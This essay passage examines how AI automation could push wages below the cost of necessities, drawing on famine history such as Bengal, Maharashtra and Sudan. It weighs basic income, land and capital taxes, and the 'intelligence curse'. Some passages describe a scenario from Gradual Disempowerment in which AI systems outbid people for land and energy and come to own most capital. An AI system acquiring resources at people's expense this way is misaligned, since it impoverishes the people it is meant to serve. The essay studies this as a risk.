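Both models treat a job done by AI as equivalent to the same job done by a person. The economist Alex Imas thinks customers will often see a difference. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), he predicts growing employment in a "relational sector" in which the person is part of what the customer buys. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and tailors in this sector, as well as artists.

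Imas starts with the history of farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. He cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, he expects people to spend more on human attention.

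He also has experimental evidence from a study with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised the value of human-made work by 44 per cent and of AI-generated work by 21 per cent. This supports the idea that buyers care who made something, but a premium on art prints is weak evidence about the wages of millions of care workers.

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and that people may spend much of their income on land, energy and computing power. In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that they may also spend it on new products. He writes that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer. Yet performers still receive almost none of total spending, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy.

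Demand for personal services also depends on what customers have left after paying for necessities. The barber in Bolpur faced no competition from machines, but he could still buy far less rice with the money from each haircut once the price of rice rose. Imas's prediction is more plausible where food, housing and energy are cheap. He is less optimistic about poor countries that depend on producing commodities for rich ones.

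The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, that no laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work at once. He compares AI with electricity, which took a long time to affect the economy after its invention, and expects future jobs to be radically different from today's. His argument is about how quickly firms put AI to use, so it is compatible with very rapid progress in what AI can do. Slow adoption would give workers time to adapt, but it would not prevent wages from eventually falling to the level that Barnett fears.

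### What has happened to wages and jobs so far

The American labour share fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), it had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century. Most of the decline therefore cannot be due to recent AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that the productivity gains so far also predate AI.

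There is little sign of mass unemployment. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement", but warned that this could change quickly. Berger (2026) notes in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that new claims for unemployment insurance were very low in September, at under 200,000 a week. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

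Young workers are an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised 2026) uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Employers had mostly cut hiring rather than dismissed people, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The result holds when technology firms are excluded, but it weakens after controlling for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The paper describes its findings as descriptive rather than causal.

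They also found that employers were adjusting employment, not base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse. It used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify highly exposed occupations. After 2023, real wage growth in these occupations was 6.7 per cent lower than elsewhere, with no detectable effect on employment. The loss was 24.3 per cent among service workers and 10.7 per cent among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect among top earners.

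The studies are hard to reconcile. If firms hire fewer young people, who usually earn less, average pay in an occupation should go up. The Apollo result is fragile, because only 11 of its 321 occupations counted as highly exposed. The economist Ben Zipperer adds that cheaper software may raise demand for workers elsewhere, according to a CNBC report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026). If so, part of the gap would come from those workers' gains. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet of a significant effect on any group's wages, but expected American workers to feel AI more through lower pay than through lost jobs.

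Pay can rise in one job and fall in another when both are exposed to the same technology. Over 40 years in which computers changed both jobs, employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent while their wages rose by 39 per cent. Employment of stock clerks rose by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent. David Autor and Neil Thompson attribute the difference to whether computers took over the simpler or the more expert tasks.

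Real wages and salaries in the United States fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to June 2026. This is nowhere near a fall to subsistence, and inflation is enough to explain it without any effect from AI.

### When necessities become dearer

A worker's wage could stay the same and still stop covering the basket of necessities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy. AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable even as total output grows. Businesses may also stop maintaining supply chains that serve people with little money. Entertainment could still be abundant, because AI would lower the cost of thinking but not of land.

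Their description of this scenario does not mention famine, but the price mechanism resembles that of a boom famine, with AI systems in the place of Calcutta's war workers. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a growing stock of data centres could keep using more electricity or land. Bowbrick could object to Sen's account of Bengal that well-paid townspeople can eat only so much rice, but that objection does not apply here.

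It does not follow that cheap AI production must raise the price of scarce things. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a third good that serves as the measure of value. In the version where everyone gives the same relative weight to land and the third good, total rent on the land is

*pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)*.

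Here *p* is the rent per unit of land, *S* is the amount of land, *M* is the economy's total stock of the third good, and *qX* is real spending on the automated good (price times quantity). People divide what is left between land and the third good in the ratio *β* to *γ*, so the rent rises only if automation reduces total spending on the automated good.

Suppose *M* is 100, *β* equals *γ*, and people spend 40 on the automated good, so the rent is 60. Automation then cuts the good's price to a tenth of what it was. If people buy five times as much, they spend 20 on it and the rent rises to 80. If they buy fifteen times as much, they spend 60 and the rent falls to 40. Food probably resembles the first case, because appetites are limited. Demand for computing or entertainment might grow enough for the rent to fall.

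Song's result shows that savings from automation need not flow into rents, but it does not rule out the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the basic model, producing the automated good uses no land. If AI production needs land and energy, AI owners can bid up the prices of both even while spending on automated goods rises. The model also does not focus on wages, and its simulations illustrate the theorems rather than forecast actual rents.

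### A worker who falls 20 short

An invented example combines the changes in wages and prices. The worker owns no property and receives no transfers. All amounts are in the same unit of money, and the basket contains food, housing and energy.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with cheaper housing and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head | 150 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Wage | 100 | 40 | 40 |
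| Price of food | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Price of housing and energy | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| Left after buying the basket | 40 | −20 | 5 |

Output per head grows tenfold and food falls to a third of its earlier price, but the worker goes from having 40 left after living costs to being 20 short of them. The shortfall equals 1.3 per cent of output per head. The worker can still afford food, so this is destitution without entitlement failure in Sen's strict sense, unless rent and energy bills must be paid first.

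In the last column, the wage has fallen just as far but there is no shortfall. The worker can still buy the whole basket with two-fifths of the old wage as long as housing and energy cost no more than 30, which is what they cost before AI.

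## What would support people whose work no longer pays?

A payment worth 1.3 per cent of output per head would have saved the worker in the last example from destitution, but someone would have to keep making that payment. Governments have a long record of using famine relief to support people whose work no longer earns them a living.

In *The Political Economy of Hunger*, Sen (2019) argues that governments should prevent famine by offering public employment, so that people at risk can command food. He adds that elections and a free press hold governments to account if they fail to do so.

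### The drought in Maharashtra

Maharashtra, a state in western India with more than 50 million people, suffered three droughts in a row between 1970 and 1973. Its cereal production fell from 124 kg per head in 1967–68 to 49 kg in 1972–73. The state government opened public works that paid cash wages and employed as many as five million people at their peak.

The government was much worse at delivering food. Its ration shops were meant to supply 12 kg of grain per person a month but supplied less than 4. Private merchants could not legally bring grain in from other states. But the relief wages had pushed up prices in Maharashtra, so merchants smuggled grain in, and local officials who feared food riots let them.

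Official figures for production and government deliveries imply that people had 90 to 100 kg of grain each in 1972–73, about 60 per cent of the usual amount. India's National Sample Survey, which asked households what they ate, found about 140 kg. The survey tends to overstate consumption, but smuggling probably explains most of the gap.

The survey also shows who went short. These are its figures for the villages of the ten worst-hit districts, in kilograms of cereals per person a month:

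| | 1967–68 | 1972–73 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large farmers | 15.6 | 12.8 | −18% |
| Small farmers | 13.4 | 11.1 | −17% |
| Farm labourers | 14.5 | 11.5 | −21% |
| All households, including other occupations | 14.0 | 11.7 | −16% |

The samples were small, at 400 to 440 households, but the contrast with Bengal is clear. Labourers lost slightly more than farmers but still ate about as much as the average villager. The rural death rate was 13.5 per thousand in 1971, 14.5 in 1972 and 13.1 in 1973. One official bulletin gives 15.6 for 1973, with a caution about the figure, but even that rate is about the same as in 1969, before the drought.

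Relief had been less successful in the state of Bihar in 1966–67, after a harvest about half the normal size. The authorities relied mainly on American food aid and free kitchens, and a ban on private trade between zones remained in force. By August 1967 coarse rice cost more than four times as much in Bihar as in Haryana. In badly affected areas, 38 per cent of the young children doctors examined had no sign of nutritional deficiency, compared with 69 per cent in Maharashtra six years later. But the Maharashtra children came from families already employed on the relief works, so the comparison is weak evidence about people the works missed.

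Maharashtra also had neighbours with grain to sell, so cash brought food in. An AI-rich economy would presumably have ample food for sale too.

### Does democracy prevent famine?

Sen's best-known political claim is that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. India is his main example. It has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence in 1947, although in the 1980s it had fewer calories available per person than most countries in sub-Saharan Africa, including several that did have famines.

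Most of the disputed cases involve elected governments in poor or divided countries. Bangladesh had an elected government during its 1974 famine, and so did Sudan when famine struck the south in 1988. Niger had an elected president in 2005, during a food crisis that Rubin (2009), in *The Entitlement Approach*, counts as a famine. Sen's defenders can answer that Bangladesh was months away from one-party rule and that much of southern Sudan had been unable to vote. These points are fair, but each narrows what counts as a "functioning" democracy. If "functioning" comes to mean that a government responds to hunger, the claim is true by definition, which is the problem de Waal found with entitlement failure.

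It is hard to show statistically how much elections help prevent famine, because famines are rare and democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful than other states. In *Mass Starvation*, de Waal gives democracy and human rights much of the credit for the near-disappearance of famine, but he also credits the ending of wars.

The claim also covers only famine. India prevented famines, but chronic malnutrition there remained at least as bad as in the famine-prone Sahel. A famine makes headlines and can bring down a minister, while a loss of income spread over twenty years may do neither. If AI made people destitute, it might well do so gradually.

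### Famines that benefit somebody

Public works require a government that wants the hungry to survive. Several of Sen's critics think he assumed this too readily. Rangasami, in *The Study of Starvation and Famine*, complains that scholars define famine as an extreme event or a sudden collapse. She sees it as a long process that ends in deaths, in which some people gain from what others lose. Watts (1991), in *Entitlements or Empowerment?*, finds Sen's approach helpful but wants it to include the class struggles that decide who owns what to begin with.

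David Keen gave an example from south-western Sudan in the 1980s. Militias armed by the government raided the Dinka people's cattle, and merchants bought livestock cheaply from the starving and sold them grain at high prices, so these groups benefited from the famine. De Waal generalises the argument. In *Mass Starvation* he argues that "to starve" should be understood as something powerful people do to powerless ones, through anything from recklessness to genocide, and in *What Mass Starvation Tells Us about World Peace* he traces famines to political and moral choices.

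The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a monitoring system backed by the United Nations, found famine in two Sudanese towns, El Fasher and besieged Kadugli, as of September 2025. Growing conditions that year were favourable, and in its *Sudan* analysis (2025) the IPC expected the harvest to reduce hunger in the country as a whole but to do little for areas with fighting. Of the 375,000 people in the worst category of hunger, 98 per cent lived in the Darfur and Kordofan regions, where the war was most intense.

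By May 2026 the IPC no longer classified any area as being in famine, according to UNICEF's *Risk of famine persists in Sudan* (2026). But the IPC (2026) said conditions in the two towns had improved largely because starving people had left for places where they could get aid or buy food. Since then El Niño has brought severe drought to more than half of Sudan, according to an October IPC alert (2026). The price of sorghum, a staple grain, has more than doubled in a year, and UN agencies see a risk of famine in 13 areas through January, as Fahmy (2026) reports in *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East*.

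Sen's framework can describe how a family's money bought less and less in Kadugli, but it does not explain why soldiers surrounded the town. A relief wage would have done little good there because armed men controlled what came in. Those who escaped could at least make some use of money.

None of these critics was writing about automation, but their argument suggests asking who would gain from the destitution of people without wages, as well as who would fail to prevent it. A company that wants the land under a town for a power station has a reason to want the residents gone, and poverty would make them easier to move.

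### Work as a way of paying people

Sen's preferred form of relief, employment on public works, needs reconsidering when labour has lost its value. When a drought puts farm labourers out of work for a season or two, public works support them until farmers hire again, and the state gets useful work for its money. If machines can always do the same digging for less than the cost of a worker's food, the job serves only as a way to pay the worker.

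Requiring hard work at low pay can still be useful because it discourages people who don't need the money, so officials need not investigate anyone's income. But this works best when only a minority is in need. If most people have no wage, the requirement excludes few of them, takes up everyone's time, and provides nothing for those too old or ill to work. The government might as well send the money. The alternatives are to give people property that yields an income, or to tax those who own such property.

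### How much would a person need to own?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argue that property will become very unequal unless governments redistribute it. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, each extra machine earns less and makes workers more valuable, so saving by the rich partly limits the inequality it creates.

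If robots could run without human workers, owners could keep adding machines without driving down what each one earns, and nearly all income would eventually go to capital. Whoever saved most and earned the best returns would pull further ahead. Small investors are already shut out of some of the fastest-growing companies, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

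This is an argument about shares, however, and a person with a tiny share of an enormous output might live well. The earlier example gives a rough idea of how tiny. Output per head was 1,500 and the basket of necessities cost 60. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same rate of return, someone with no wage would need

*60 / 1,500 = 4 per cent*

of an average holding. The rate of return does not matter, because it raises the average person's income and the small owner's in the same proportion. Someone who earned only half the usual return would need 8 per cent.

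Many people own less than that. The poorer half of Americans hold about 1 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own, so their average holding is about 2 per cent of the average for all Americans. 42 per cent of Americans own no shares, and about a quarter have no net wealth.

What people own matters as well as how much. About half the wealth of the poorer half is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to profiting from automation. They are right that it won't help its owner keep up with the rich, but it may be the best protection against destitution a poor person can own. Housing and energy made up 50 of the 60 in the example, and a homeowner pays no rent, however high rents go. Owning a home therefore provides a little of what Sen called trade-independent security.

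Small holdings are also easy to lose. A person who squanders an inheritance today can go back to work, but in a fully automated economy that person and any children might never recover. The essay therefore raises the possibility of a legal limit on how fast people may spend their assets. Families in famines face the same danger when they sell land to buy food, and one sign that relief worked in Maharashtra is that families there sold very little land.

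One of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* argued in a comment on the essay that AIs, rather than the heirs of today's rich, are likely to end up owning most capital. Rapid change creates new kinds of assets, AIs would know more about them than human investors, and no index fund could cover them all. If that is right, a 4 per cent holding bought today might shrink to nothing, and handing out shares once would not be enough.

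### Taxes, basic income and public shares

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no requirement to work. Paying each person 60 in the example would cost 4 per cent of output. Governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so the difficulty is finding something else to tax.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would tax consumption first. If AI displaces workers, wages stop being a useful tax base, but people with income from capital still spend it. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of output themselves, for example to build more AI. Human spending would then become too small a base, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems. They compare setting the rate to deciding how much to harvest, because what the government takes this year cannot grow for the next.

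Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would do little economic damage in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. But they object that ownership would still concentrate. They prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances, even though it would slow growth more than such taxes do today.

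Preventing destitution takes much less revenue than preventing inequality. Income from land and other natural resources is about 5 per cent of the world total, which is too little, according to the essay, to keep inequality in check. In the example it would come to 75 per head, enough to buy everyone the basket with 15 left over if the state could collect nearly all of it. Revenue from a land tax would also rise if AI companies bid up rents and made necessities more expensive. Owners can't move land to avoid the tax, though officials find it hard to separate the value of a field from that of the irrigation under it.

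Governments could instead own shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Alaska has done something like this with oil since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund. A hungry family cannot sell a public fund, as it could its own shares, but politicians can spend the fund on other things or cut the dividend.

A payment fixed in money, whatever its source, could lose its buying power, as farm wages did in Bengal. To prevent this, a basic income has to rise with the price of essential goods, or the state has to supply some of those goods directly, as employers and officials did for Calcutta's war workers.

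### Would governments still pay?

All of these schemes depend on somebody choosing to keep them going. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave the name "intelligence curse" to the fear that nobody would. They were thinking of the resource curse, the tendency of some states that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments and firms provide schools, health care and decent pay partly because they need productive workers, and governments need the taxes those workers pay.
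2. AI will do the work, so revenue will come from whoever owns the AI.
3. Governments and firms will then have less reason to spend money on people.
4. People who have no work to withhold and little tax to pay will be unable to make them.

The first step seems right, if incomplete, and the second follows from the definition of full automation. The other two are harder to judge. Trammell and Patel discuss a historical version of the argument, in which industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise. On this view, workers would gradually lose political power once their labour was no longer needed.

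Pensions show that people don't have to be productive to receive support. Rich democracies spend heavily on people who have stopped working, and nobody expects to get the money back. But pensioners have unusual advantages. They vote in large numbers, most believe they have paid for their pensions, and younger people expect to be old themselves one day. Working adults would also have to support their parents if the state did not. Bismarck's Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889 largely to win over industrial workers, whose loyalty was valuable to the state. Pensions therefore don't show that support would last in a country where hardly anyone was productive.

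States that live off oil come closer to that case. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it saves the revenue in a publicly owned fund. In Equatorial Guinea a ruling family was already in control, and most people stayed poor as the oil money came in. Kuwait and Qatar fit the theory less well, because neither is a democracy, yet both support their citizens generously. The migrants who do most of the work there have few claims on the state, so support depends much more on citizenship than on being useful to the economy.

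These few cases fit a weaker version of the argument, in which a government that no longer needs workers loses one reason to look after people, and the outcome depends on its other reasons. Elections are one of these, and the ministers who paid five million people in Maharashtra did not do it for what the works produced. But Norway's example suggests the institutions must be in place before the money arrives, while people still have some power to insist on them.

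If a government can rely on robot soldiers, people also need some power to back up their votes. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep a say because real power may come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and AI could spread the ability to destroy widely. They compare keeping power this way to going to the gym once jobs no longer keep people fit. This is the weakest part of their essay, for reasons given in the same reply. Biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and a government whose people had that destructive ability would have a motive to control them, or to want fewer of them.

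### Countries that own little AI

A government can tax only income and wealth that it can reach. Poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones for about 75 years, largely by importing equipment that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop if machines can replace labour. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

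That would leave room for poor countries to become richer in absolute terms. But if AI made clothing exports and call-centre work nearly worthless, a country that relies on them to pay for its food and fuel could suffer a trade entitlement failure as a nation, somewhat as Bangladesh did in 1974 when it lacked the dollars to buy grain. Minerals would help some countries, but foreigners own many of these minerals, including about half of South Africa's.

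Taxing capital at home would not raise much either if its owners could easily move it. In the essay's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. With returns of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade. With returns of 100 per cent, this takes a year. Robot factories would be easier to move because they would not need skilled local workers, and some might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

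Finally, rich countries could share what they collect, either through a global tax on capital or through aid. Trammell and Patel call the hope of international redistribution utopian, and recent experience gives little reason to disagree. The UN food agencies expect hunger to worsen in 16 countries by May 2027, and Fahmy reports that they list steep cuts in aid among the causes.
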